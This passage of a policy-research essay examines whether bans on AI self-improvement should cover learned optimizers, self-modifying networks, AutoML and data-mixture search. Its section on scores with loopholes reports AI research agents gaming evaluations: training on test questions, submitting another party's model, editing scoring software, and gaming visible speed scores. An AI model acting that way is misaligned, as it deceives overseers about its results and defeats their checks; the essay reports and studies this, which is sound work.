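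Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared VeLO with five hand-written optimizers on default settings, using four standard tasks. VeLO is supposed to need no tuning, but the user must state the length of the run in advance. Given the full length, VeLO reached the training target on one task and missed it on another; given 75% of the length, it missed the first and reached the second. On a speed score where 1 means fastest on every task, Adam scored 1.00 on training targets and VeLO 0.19. On validation targets, VeLO scored 0.71 and Adam 0.24. Rezk and colleagues suspect that VeLO did better on validation partly because overfitting hurts validation results on several of the tasks, which favors an optimizer that fits the training data less closely.

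MIRI's draft treaty would treat VeLO strangely. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, put its meta-training at about ten times the computation of GPT-3, which comes to roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If meta-training counts as one run, that is three times the level at which the treaty bans training, for a system that can do nothing except suggest weight changes. (The estimate probably rests on chip time, and tiny tasks rarely keep a chip busy, so the true count may be lower.)

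### Better optimizers for a few hours of computing

Meta-training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours, using images shrunk to 8×8 pixels. VeLO took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, though on different chips. Moudgil and colleagues had Celo2's network learn only the direction of each update. Software rescales the network's output to a standard size, and the user tunes the learning rate as with Adam. Celo2 stayed stable when training a language model a million times larger than anything in its meta-training.

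Much of Celo2 is hand-designed. It uses a matrix step from Muon, the human-designed optimizer that did well in the speed contests, and uses AdamW for some of the weights. On a language model with 124 million weights, a version of Celo2 with one extra hand-set number reached a final loss of 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon. The two differ only in the input to the matrix step, which is a learned update in Celo2 and an average of past gradients in Muon, so the learned update barely lowered the loss in this test.

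Huang and colleagues' method, applied to Celo2, beat AdamW and Muon at 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did best at 1.3 billion. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, train a network to set how much each stretch of past gradients counts. Across twelve small tasks, their optimizer did 5.3% better on average than Adam with default settings. Against the same baseline, VeLO did 4.5% better, tuned Adam 2.9% better and Celo2 6.0% worse. Celo2's result here is hard to reconcile with its results elsewhere, which suggests that the ranking depends a good deal on who sets the test.

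| Optimizer | Meta-training | Largest model tested | Result on that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | About 4,000 TPU-months | 8 billion weights | Unstable, and worse than an untuned hand-written optimizer |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | Stable, and competitive with tuned AdamW |
| Celo2 with Huang and colleagues' method | Under 7 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | Better than Celo2, worse than Muon |
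| Choi and colleagues | 0.87 GPU-hours | 110 million | Level with Adam |

A compute threshold would miss all the recent learned optimizers. Seven hours on an H100 at full speed is about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or 1/400 of the treaty's reporting threshold. Only the draft's research restrictions, which name optimizers, would apply.

### A machine-made rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its update rule has to determine what the agent should learn from each experience as well as how far to move the weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to discover such a rule by machine. A larger attempt at Google DeepMind appeared in *Nature* in 2025, and *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it on the project's website.

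A neural network called the meta-network defines the loss that each agent tries to lower. It starts with random weights, so the loss is also random at first. Many agents learn in separate environments using the same meta-network, and a gradient computed from their performance improves it. The agents also make some predictions whose meaning people did not specify. By the end of training, these predictions contained useful information, such as whether a large reward was about to arrive.

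A learning rule that Oh and colleagues discovered on 57 Atari games worked on other kinds of game without changes. They discovered a second rule by adding harder environments, and they report that performance rose with the number and variety of environments. On several benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or beat the best human-designed ones. This is stronger evidence for machine-made learning rules than the language-model results, where the margins over Muon are small.

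ControlAI's rule would clearly cover the meta-network, as it would any learned optimizer. But nothing here improves itself, because agents trained with the finished learning rule don't revise it, and the method that discovered it didn't change during the process.

### Optimizers that train optimizers

A learned optimizer is a neural network, so another learned optimizer can train it. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reports using a finished optimizer, which had been trained with a hand-written rule, to train new ones from scratch. The paper compares this to a compiler that compiles its own source code.

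Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed the hand-written rule. They started with ten learned optimizers with random weights, and no Adam anywhere. The system had three layers:

- At the bottom, a learned optimizer trained ordinary models, such as image classifiers.
- In the middle, a second learned optimizer from the same group used the results to update the first one's weights.
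- At the top, a form of PBT compared two optimizers on 100 tasks about every three hours and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that had been training it.

Half the time, PBT also assigned a new trainer at random from the group.

The optimizers' skill at lowering a loss fed back into their own training. If optimizer A improved, it became better at training classifiers, and also at training optimizer B whenever PBT made it B's trainer. A better B could later train A. The optimizers improved little in the first few days, because those doing the training were as poor as those being trained, and some runs diverged. Then they matched Adam at a single fixed learning rate, and their own training sped up. After ten days they outperformed Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task, at least on the kinds of task they had trained on. Metz and colleagues call the system one of the first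 in machine learning to speed up its own learning by training itself.

The word "itself" is slightly imprecise, because the optimizers improve each other. The group improves itself even if no single optimizer does. The Beijing statement's ban on systems that improve themselves would cover the experiment if "system" means the group, but might not if it means a single optimizer. A lab could avoid the word "itself" by using two optimizers that improve each other.

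VeLO's developers tried the same thing a year later on a much larger scale, with about 4,000 machines. When VeLO was used to train a new copy of its own design, it made progress at first and matched tuned Adam on more than half the tasks, but it got no further and the run diverged. VeLO could train an older, simpler kind of learned optimizer, which kept improving throughout the three-day run. Metz and colleagues concluded in the VeLO paper that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". The 2026 optimizers do not train themselves either; Huang and colleagues meta-train theirs with AdamW.

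### Networks that rewrite their own weights

The other route to self-reference uses a single network instead of a group. In 1993 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a recurrent network that can read and change its own weights while it runs, including the weights that control the reading and changing. In principle, such a network can learn, learn how to learn, and so on, without a separate program for each level. The idea remained mostly theoretical for decades.

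Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a practical version. At each step, the weight matrix $W$ turns its input into an answer and also into instructions for changing $W$. Leaving out some scaling functions, the change is

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The key $k_t$ selects what to change, $\bar v_t$ is what the matrix currently returns for that key, $v_t$ is what it should return, and $\beta_t$ sets how far to go. All four come from $W_{t-1}$. Irie and colleagues report competitive results on learning new categories from a few examples and on a set of computer-generated games. However, ordinary gradient descent had set the starting weights, and the matrix could not change the formula above.

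Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber dropped that outer gradient descent in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022). Their networks modify themselves, and a simple scheduler gives more running time to versions that score higher. The method worked on small problems, such as choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. People still wrote the scheduler and chose the score, but very little else is outside the self-modifying process.

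Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the theoretical design that inspired the Darwin Gödel Machine, is the limit of this line of work. It contains a formal description of its own hardware and software, a goal in the form of a utility $U$, and a program that searches for proofs. It may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{rewrite now}] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep searching}]$$

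The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available choice if the description is correct. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements can't be proved in the system, and some useful rewrites may depend on them. The machine never changes if it finds no proof, so it might never improve.

### What held the gains down

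None of these loops led to runaway improvement. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the 2021 experiment stopped after ten days with its optimizers ahead of tuned Adam, and nobody knows how much further they would have improved. Still, there are good reasons to expect such a loop to level off.

The ten optimizers could change their weights but not their layout, inputs or type of output. An optimizer can't give a classifier another layer or better photographs, so even a perfect one could do no more than quickly reach the lowest loss that the model and data allow. Further rounds would then bring no improvement.

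The tasks people supplied also limited what was learned. The optimizers got better at those tasks, but training a learned optimizer is an unusual one. Even VeLO, whose training tasks included some small learned optimizers, could not train a full-scale optimizer of its own design. Oh and colleagues' rule kept improving with more environments, but people supplied those too.

Computing power was the third limit. The 2021 run used a cluster of 500,000 processor cores for ten days, or 120 million core-hours. This limit has since weakened a great deal, and Celo2 needed just 4.5 hours. But the savings came from people redesigning the optimizer and its training, not from self-training.

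Self-reference by itself doesn't decide whether gains compound. Suppose the first round of a loop brings a gain $G$ and each later round brings a fraction $r$ of the one before. The total is

$$G + rG + r^2G + \dots = \frac{G}{1-r} \qquad (r < 1)$$

Yampolskiy's imagined code optimizer gained 20% and then 3%, so $r$ is 0.15 and the total comes to about 23.5%. The gains add up without limit only if $r$ stays at 1 or above. When an optimizer's form is fixed, $r$ falls because the easy improvements run out. An agent that can also change its form, its data and its tasks has more ways to keep $r$ up.

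### Should a ban turn on self-reference or on gain?

A ban on self-reference would cover the 2021 experiment and Irie and colleagues' network, neither of which has led to a much more capable model. It would not cover Celo2, because a hand-written optimizer trained it, or Lion, because random mutation found it. Yet an optimizer like Celo2 or Lion could make a frontier model substantially cheaper to train.

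Such a ban could also cover ordinary language models by accident. DeltaNet, one of the operators in Nemotron-Flash, updates an internal memory matrix as it reads, using nearly the same formula as Irie and colleagues' network, but separate, fixed weights determine its updates. A statute about networks that "modify their own weights while running" would probably fail to distinguish between the two.

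Under a ban based on gain, whether a new method is allowed would depend on how much less computation it needs to reach the same loss. This fits Scher and colleagues' worry about efficiency better than ControlAI's worry about who does the improving. The gain is also hard to measure. The optimizer that beat Muon at 124 million weights lost to it at 1.3 billion, so a lab would have to test a new method near full scale, by which time it would already have developed the method.

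The better objection comes from the 2021 experiment. A regulator who measured the gain on the second day would have found ten optimizers much worse than Adam and ended the inquiry, even though the feedback that later improved them was already in place.

Gain still seems a better trigger for a prohibition than self-reference, because gain can undermine a compute cap even without self-reference, and self-reference harms nobody if it produces no gain. Self-reference is more useful as a reason to keep measuring. When a system's output goes back into the process that improves it, the regulator learns little from a single test and needs to know whether each round is adding less than the last.

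## Whether an objective fixed from outside keeps a search in bounds

Measuring whether each round of improvement adds less than the last requires a score. In AutoML people choose that score, which is another reason to exempt these methods from a ban. The engineer with the cat-and-dog photographs chooses validation accuracy. The tuner can't redefine accuracy and has no other objective, so it can only look for a classifier that labels photographs well.

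The argument claims that people set the score, that the search cannot alter it, and that a high score means the result is what people intended. The first claim is true of nearly everything called AutoML, and the second is true of any search that only picks values from a list. Only the third would keep a search in bounds, and it can be false even when the other two are true.

### The luckiest of a thousand models

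The third claim can fail through chance alone. Suppose a search compares 1,000 classifiers that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on 3,600 validation photographs. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{3600}} = 0.005$$

or half a percentage point. Some classifiers will look better than they are and some worse, and the search picks the one that looks best. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner's expected luck, counted in standard errors, is

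$$E_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \phi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For 1,000 candidates this comes to 3.24, so the winner looks about $3.24 \times 0.5 \approx 1.6$ points better than it is. The fifty-run search would overstate its winner by 1.1 points, and a search over a million candidates by 2.4. (In practice the candidates all face the same photographs, so they share some of their luck and the gap is smaller. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, it halves.)

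Picking the wrong classifier matters only when some are better than others. If one of the 1,000 were truly a point better than the rest, it would score highest only about 12% of the time.

A long search can also make a model worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 small artificial data sets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier on each. The tuner's score was an error estimate from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Because the data were artificial, Cawley and Talbot could calculate the true error. On average, the tuner's score improved throughout the 100 steps of the search. But the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps, then slowly rose because the later steps were fitting quirks of the sample.

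Their explanation separates two ways in which a score $g$ can miss the true performance $G$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-G)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[g-G]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(g-\mathbb{E}[g])^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is bias and the second is variance. An unbiased score is not enough, because it can still vary a lot from sample to sample, and a search will exploit that variation.

How often this matters in practice depends on the data. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalyzed a large collection of published tuning runs to see whether each search had ended with a worse model than one it had already found and dropped. Among runs that had found some real improvement, about 60% showed no such loss. In about 10%, the final settings did no better than the first ones tried. Some collections showed almost no losses, while in others more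 than half the runs had some. They also cite a study of Kaggle's machine-learning contests that found little overfitting even though contestants had tested against the same data many times.

This kind of failure is mostly reassuring to someone worried about dangerous capabilities, because the resulting model is weaker than its score suggests. It is more troubling if the score measures safety. If a lab trained 1,000 variants of a model and kept the one with the best result on a safety test, that model would look safer than it is, even if nobody had tampered with the test.

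### Scores with loopholes

A search can also find real flaws in a scorer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by mutation and selection. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over. In another project, the program-repair tool GenProg had to fix faulty sorting code, and its tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the code return an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order.

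Robert Feldt had a similar experience in 1997 with software for braking aircraft on a carrier deck. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed in memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero, which counted as a very gentle landing.

In all three cases, people set the score and the search did not change it. The search had no other goal either. It mutated candidates at random and kept whatever scored well, and a loophole was often easier to reach than the intended solution.

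The second claim can also be false. In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One program deleted those files, which left the scorer with nothing to compare against, so it gave perfect scores to that program and to others in the population.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such failures are. But they think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between the score and what the researchers intended. The fifty-run search is much less exposed to this problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of AI agents on machine-learning tasks, lists a large range of actions, a fuzzy objective and broad permissions as features that make automated research prone to gaming. A learning-rate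 search has none of these features, and it can't take actions such as deleting a file.

Language-model agents that do machine-learning research have at least the first and the last. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents ten hours on one H100 chip to train a small language model to do well on a particular benchmark. The rules forbade training on the test questions and substituting another model. The agents mostly knew the rules, and some restated them in their notes, but several still trained on test material, and one submitted a finished model that someone else had trained. In an earlier version of the experiment, with simpler instructions, an agent edited the scoring software to raise its result.

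Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, and the automated checker also flagged it most often, 12 times in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suspect that more capable agents are better at finding loopholes. That may be right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second on the benchmark and had no flags.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

The obvious remedy is to set up the search so that the second claim is true, and there is good evidence that this helps. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, ran research agents on 30 Kaggle contests and compared two ways of scoring them. In one, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own results. In the other, separate software scored every candidate on the same hidden tenth of the data, and the final choice was based on another hidden tenth.

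With self-reported scores, the agents ranked on average at the 56.8th percentile of contest entries after one day and the 56.3rd after three, so two more days did not improve their ranking. With fixed, hidden scores, they averaged the 71.8th percentile after one day and the 76.0th after three. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the stalled progress to inconsistent scoring rather than overfitting, which earlier researchers had blamed. Their evidence is that choosing the final entry by its search score worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on unseen data.

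This supports the exemption only in part, because fixing the score from outside made the search more powerful as well as more trustworthy. A law that required fixed scores would make automated research easier to check, but would probably also speed it up.

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) argues for a similar separation by comparing automated research to fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to find faults. In fuzzing, a measure that takes little compute, how much of the code the inputs have reached, guides the search, while a protected check tests whether a fault is real. Most automated research systems use one score for both jobs. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) also relies on structure instead of instructions. Its system records each experiment's prediction and outcome on a card that cannot be changed afterwards.

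A ban on touching the scorer would sometimes forbid useful repairs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which an AI agent repeatedly rewrites the code of a research agent. People fixed the rule that a rewrite is accepted if it improves the average score on data that the agent being rewritten never sees. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. One task's scoring script had a fault that crashed the whole evaluation whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent contained a patch that prevented these crashes.

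The patched script measured what people had wanted it to measure, though the patch presumably also raised the agent's own score. A regulator who knew only that the agent had interfered with its evaluation might put the patch in the same class as GenProg's deleted files. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing what the score was meant to measure.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on writing fast routines for graphics chips, a task that had played no part in the selection. The agents saw how fast each routine ran on its own, and the researchers then checked whether the gain survived inside a real training program. The original agent gamed the visible score in 55% of 38 cases, the final, self-edited agent in 32%, and an agent that people had developed over two years in 39%. The sample is small, and nobody knows which rewrites made the difference, but the agent gamed the visible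 score less often after editing itself under a fixed and hidden score.

### Capture the Flag and its two objectives

Each search described so far has one score that matters. Many systems have several nested scores, some of which change during training. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents at DeepMind to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

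Winning is a poor signal to learn from, because an agent makes thousands of moves before it gets a single result. Agents that received a reward only for winning learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent an internal reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent, and let PBT adjust how much each event was worth. With $e_t$ for the event at time $t$, $r$ for the agent's table of rewards, and $\gamma$ for a number that makes later rewards count for less, the two objectives are

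$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(e_t)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = P(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

Ordinary training raised the inner objective, while PBT selected agents, along with their reward tables, by their chances of winning.

The two objectives can conflict. Suppose an agent's table gives 1 point for picking up the flag and 2 for capturing it. An agent that picks up the flag five times without capturing it earns 5 points and may well lose the match, while one that wins 1–0 with a single pickup earns 3. Training on this table alone would favor the first way of playing. PBT would tend to eliminate the table, because agents that used it would lose.

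The tables changed a good deal during training. Picking up the flag carried a large reward early on, but that reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. The finished agents were better than strong human players. Two professional game testers, after twelve hours of practice against a pair of agents, won only a quarter of their games.

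Whether these agents had a fixed objective depends on whether the law treats winning or the reward table as the objective. The goal of winning never changed, but PBT changed the reward table throughout, without anyone approving the changes. Applying Khanna's proposed ban on models that alter their "core objectives" without human involvement would therefore require deciding which of the two is core. Even if it is the reward table, the software altered it, not the model.

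A ban on any search that changes an inner objective would cover far too much, because ordinary hyperparameter search does this all the time. The product-review tuner, for example, did it when it set the penalty in the training loss. But a ban that applied only when the outermost objective changed would allow nearly everything. It would allow AIDE², which had a fixed rule for accepting rewrites, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had fixed programming benchmarks, though both are the kind of self-editing agent that supporters of a ban have in mind.

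It seems better to start with the outer layer, because its score determines which changes are kept. The test should then cover who can change that score and what the search can reach, including the files and programs that compute the score. Regulators would also have to examine the finished model separately, because an agent keeps habits it learned from the inner rewards after training, and a fixed outer score removes only the habits that lower that score.

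### Predicting text better

A search may produce something that a ban was meant to prevent even if people choose the score, the search can't alter it, and a high score means exactly what they intended. For example, a lab can use a search to make a language model better at predicting held-out text. This score is as fixed and external as accuracy on cat photographs, but the text includes arithmetic, computer code, chemistry and legal argument. A model that predicts all of it better will usually have become more capable at many of those things. Because the score is a single number, it doesn't show which abilities improved.

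Karpathy's autoresearch shows how little one can tell about a search from its objective. According to Fortune (2026), critics said that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, and he replied that older methods such as neural architecture search were not nearly as powerful. Both could be right, because an ordinary tuner and an agent that rewrites the training code can work towards the same validation score. A rule based only on that score would have to treat them alike.

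Drexler would reply that a narrow task keeps a system's abilities narrow, and some of the evidence supports this. In *PostTrainBench*, one agent trained a small Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's general-purpose version. Rank and colleagues caution that training for one benchmark makes a model more specialized and less general. In that case the score did limit what the search produced, but only because it measured one skill.

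AIDE² is a harder case. Its selection tasks covered machine learning, combinatorial puzzles and the design of AI agents, but the rewritten agents also did much better than the original at improving a physics-based weather model, which resembled nothing in those tasks. Srikanth and colleagues see this as a strength, which it is for a research tool, but it is a problem for an exemption because the agents improved at work well outside what the score had measured.

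A fixed objective guarantees that the search scores every candidate by the same standard. People can therefore read the standard in advance, compare results over time, and test the winner against a second score that the search never used. But the winner may still not do what they hoped, and a fixed objective does not limit what the winner can do. For the cat-and-dog tuner, the limit comes from the task, because even a perfect score means only that the classifier never mistakes a cat for a dog. An exemption based on fixed objectives would have to define how broad the objective may be, and "predict text better" would be too broad.

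## Searching for data mixtures and training recipes

A company that trains a language model has to decide what shares of the training text should be web pages, computer code and mathematics. Because these shares are just numbers that add up to 100%, an automated tuner can search for them much as it would for a learning rate. Humans write the tuner, list the sources and choose the score, usually the loss on held-out text, so the search has the features that people cite for exempting AutoML from a ban. Yet the shares help determine whether the finished model can write programs or solve equations. An exemption for hyperparameter search would therefore give a frontier lab a loophole for using automated search to make its models more capable.

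### A few numbers that change what a model can do

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write the problem with the same two-loop formula as hyperparameter tuning. The outer loop picks the shares and the inner loop trains a model on them. Developers of multilingual models often reduce the choice to a single number, a temperature $T$. If source $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the available text, its share of the training text is

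$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the available text is 80% web pages, 15% code and 5% mathematics. A temperature of 1 keeps those shares, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 59.4%, 25.7% and 14.9%. Changing this one setting nearly triples the share of mathematics, and the engineer's random search could pick its value from a list without any change to the search code.

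In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured how much the data mixture matters by training 64 models with a billion weights each on the same amount of text but in different mixtures. Scores ranged from 18.9 to 33.5 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and from 33.0 to 43.4 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description. On a test of social reasoning, the best and worst models differed by only 1.5 points. Some of the mixtures were extreme, so a lab that already had a sensible one would gain less than these ranges suggest.

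The data mixture used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, also affects later stages. Chen and colleagues warn that too much text from narrow or biased sources can make safety training harder. A regulator might want to know each source's share of the mixture for that reason alone.

### How DoReMi sets the shares

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used two small models to choose the mix of training text for a large one. They trained a reference model on a starting mix. They then trained a proxy model of the same size, giving more weight to any source on which it performed worse than the reference. They then trained the large model on the resulting mix.

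The lag on source $i$ is its excess loss $\lambda_i$, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference's, with negative differences counted as zero. Subtracting the reference's loss matters because some text is hard for every model. A list of random phone numbers produces a high loss however long a model trains on it, so a method that followed the raw loss would waste effort there. With $q_i$ for the current weight of source $i$ and $k$ for the number of sources, each update is

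$$q_i \leftarrow (1-c)\,\frac{q_i\, e^{\eta \lambda_i}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta \lambda_j}} + \frac{c}{k}$$

Xie and colleagues set the step size $\eta$ to 1 and $c$ to 0.001, which keeps every source from disappearing entirely.

Suppose web pages, code and mathematics each start with a weight of one third, and the excess losses are 0.1, 0.6 and 0. The exponentials are 1.105, 1.822 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 3.927, and applying the small correction gives 28.1% for web pages, 46.4% for code and 25.5% for mathematics. Code gains because the reference model's lower loss on it shows that a model of this size can learn more of it than the proxy has so far. The proxy then takes a training step with the new weights, and the cycle repeats. At the end, DoReMi averages the weights over all the steps and discards the proxy.

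Xie and colleagues tested the method on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Using models with 280 million weights, DoReMi raised the share of one broad web source from 11.2% to 60.6% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. A model with eight billion weights trained on the new mixture predicted text from all 22 sources better than one trained on the original mixture, including text from the sources that DoReMi had cut. Its average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 points higher, and it matched the other model's accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

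The search itself used 8% as much computation as the full training run. Reaching the old accuracy therefore took

$$\frac{75{,}000}{200{,}000} + 0.08 = 0.455$$

of the original computation, a saving of about 2.2 times.

That result depends heavily on the setup. When Xie and colleagues used a proxy with a billion weights, DoReMi favored a different web source and helped the large model less. It also had a smaller effect on another dataset, which had eight sources. DoReMi had plenty of room to improve on the Pile's original shares, which were rules of thumb. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, RegMix matched or beat DoReMi with a tenth of the computation, and they report that methods like DoReMi are often unstable. Simple rules such as sampling each source in proportion to its size remain strong baselines, according to Chen and colleagues.

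### Predicting the best mixture

RegMix replaces DoReMi's one long proxy run with many tiny, independent ones. Liu and colleagues trained 512 models with a million weights each on random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile. Each model saw a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then fitted a regression model that predicts a model's loss from each source's share of the mixture. Predicting the loss for a million untried mixtures took less than ten seconds of processor time. To guard against errors in the predictions, they averaged the 100 mixtures with the best predicted results and trained the large model on that average.

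The ranking of mixtures predicted from the tiny models had a 97% correlation with the actual ranking from 64 models with a billion weights each, which were a thousand times larger and had trained on 25 times as much text. The mixture RegMix chose outperformed every mixture those models had used. In further tests, with models of up to seven billion weights trained on up to 100 billion tokens, RegMix consistently beat a mixture that people had selected. General web text helped more than Wikipedia, although developers had long given Wikipedia extra weight for its quality.

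Other methods assume a formula for the relationship. In Data Mixing Laws, which *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) discusses as an example of this approach, the loss on source $i$ follows

$$L_i(q) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, q_j\Big)$$

The small training runs supply the values of $c_i$, $k_i$ and $t_{ij}$. A negative $t_{ij}$ means that more text from source $j$ improves predictions on source $i$, so the formula can represent, for example, code helping with mathematics. A related method, BiMix, also takes the amount of data into account. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that RegMix, DoReMi and Data Mixing Laws need new training runs when the datasets change.

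NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) sorts documents into clusters by content, then searches in rounds for a good mixture of the clusters. Each round trains small models on some mixtures and fits a predictor, which is used to choose the mixtures to try next. This is close to Bayesian optimization, but it tunes each cluster's share of the data instead of settings such as learning rates. A model with about a billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens of the chosen mixture, beat Meta's similar-sized Llama 3.2 by 2.0% on average. The two models differ in more than their mixtures, so the search may not account for the whole gain.

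*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) introduces DeMix, a method that tests data mixtures without training a new model for each one. DeMix trains one model per dataset and averages their weights to approximate a model trained on a blend. To estimate the effect of 60% web pages, 30% code and 10% mathematics, it adds up 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 times the weights of the three models and tests the result. In the paper's comparisons, DeMix found the best balance of general language, mathematics and programming. The project also released a collection of 22 trillion tokens with tested mixture proportions, so other developers can use the result without running a search.

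DeMix makes trials harder to count under MIRI's draft treaty. A search over a thousand blends might contain only a handful of training runs, because averaging weights is not training in the ordinary sense.

### From small models to large ones

A cheap search on small models is useful to a frontier lab only if its results still hold at a much larger scale. Some settings need a correction first. Consider one artificial neuron with $n$ inputs $x_j$. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\alpha$, mostly in directions that push the neuron's output the same way, so one step changes the output by about

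$$\Delta y \approx \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j|$$

The sum grows in proportion to $n$, so a learning rate that suits a narrow network changes a wide one far too much at each step. Maximal update parametrization, a set of rules for scaling up a network, compensates by dividing the inner layers' learning rate by the ratio of the new width to the old. If a search on a network 256 units wide settles on 0.01, a network 32 times wider, at 8,192 units, should use about 0.0003. The rules also rescale the starting weights and the output layer. The lab can then tune only the small network and calculate the settings for the large one.

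Data mixtures have no such conversion rule, so developers rely on the ranking staying the same or on scaling laws. A scaling law is a curve fitted to several small runs that predicts the loss at larger amounts of computation. Suppose two recipes approach the same minimum loss, and their distances from it after $C$ FLOP are

$$A(C) = 5\,C^{-0.05}, \qquad B(C) = 8.5\,C^{-0.06}$$

Recipe A is ahead at $10^{20}$ FLOP, with 0.500 against B's 0.536, but recipe B is ahead at $10^{26}$ FLOP, with 0.234 against A's 0.251. A lab that compared the recipes at only one small size would choose the wrong one, while a lab that fitted both curves could see that B was improving faster. However, small errors in the exponents greatly affect predictions across a millionfold increase in compute.

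Many real improvements behave like recipe B. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that help little or do harm in small runs but become more valuable as computation grows. This limits what a lab can learn from searches that use small runs. RegMix's largest ranking test used runs of about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, and a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP is more than 600,000 times larger. But a recipe can save a lot of computation without being the best possible, and the lab can test a few finalists at intermediate sizes.

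### Frontier models with less training compute

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to a proposal that labs use this loss to set common limits on development. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. It also says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above $10^{26}$ FLOP.

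California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that number to identify frontier models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, says the number includes the training that follows pretraining, and calls the news bad for international agreements based on monitoring computation. Vladimir Nesov replies that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that the strongest models used more. Nesov guesses that matching Claude Fable 5 would still take about $10^{26}$ FLOP even with the latest improvements. MIRI's draft treaty, which bans training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, would still cover such a run.

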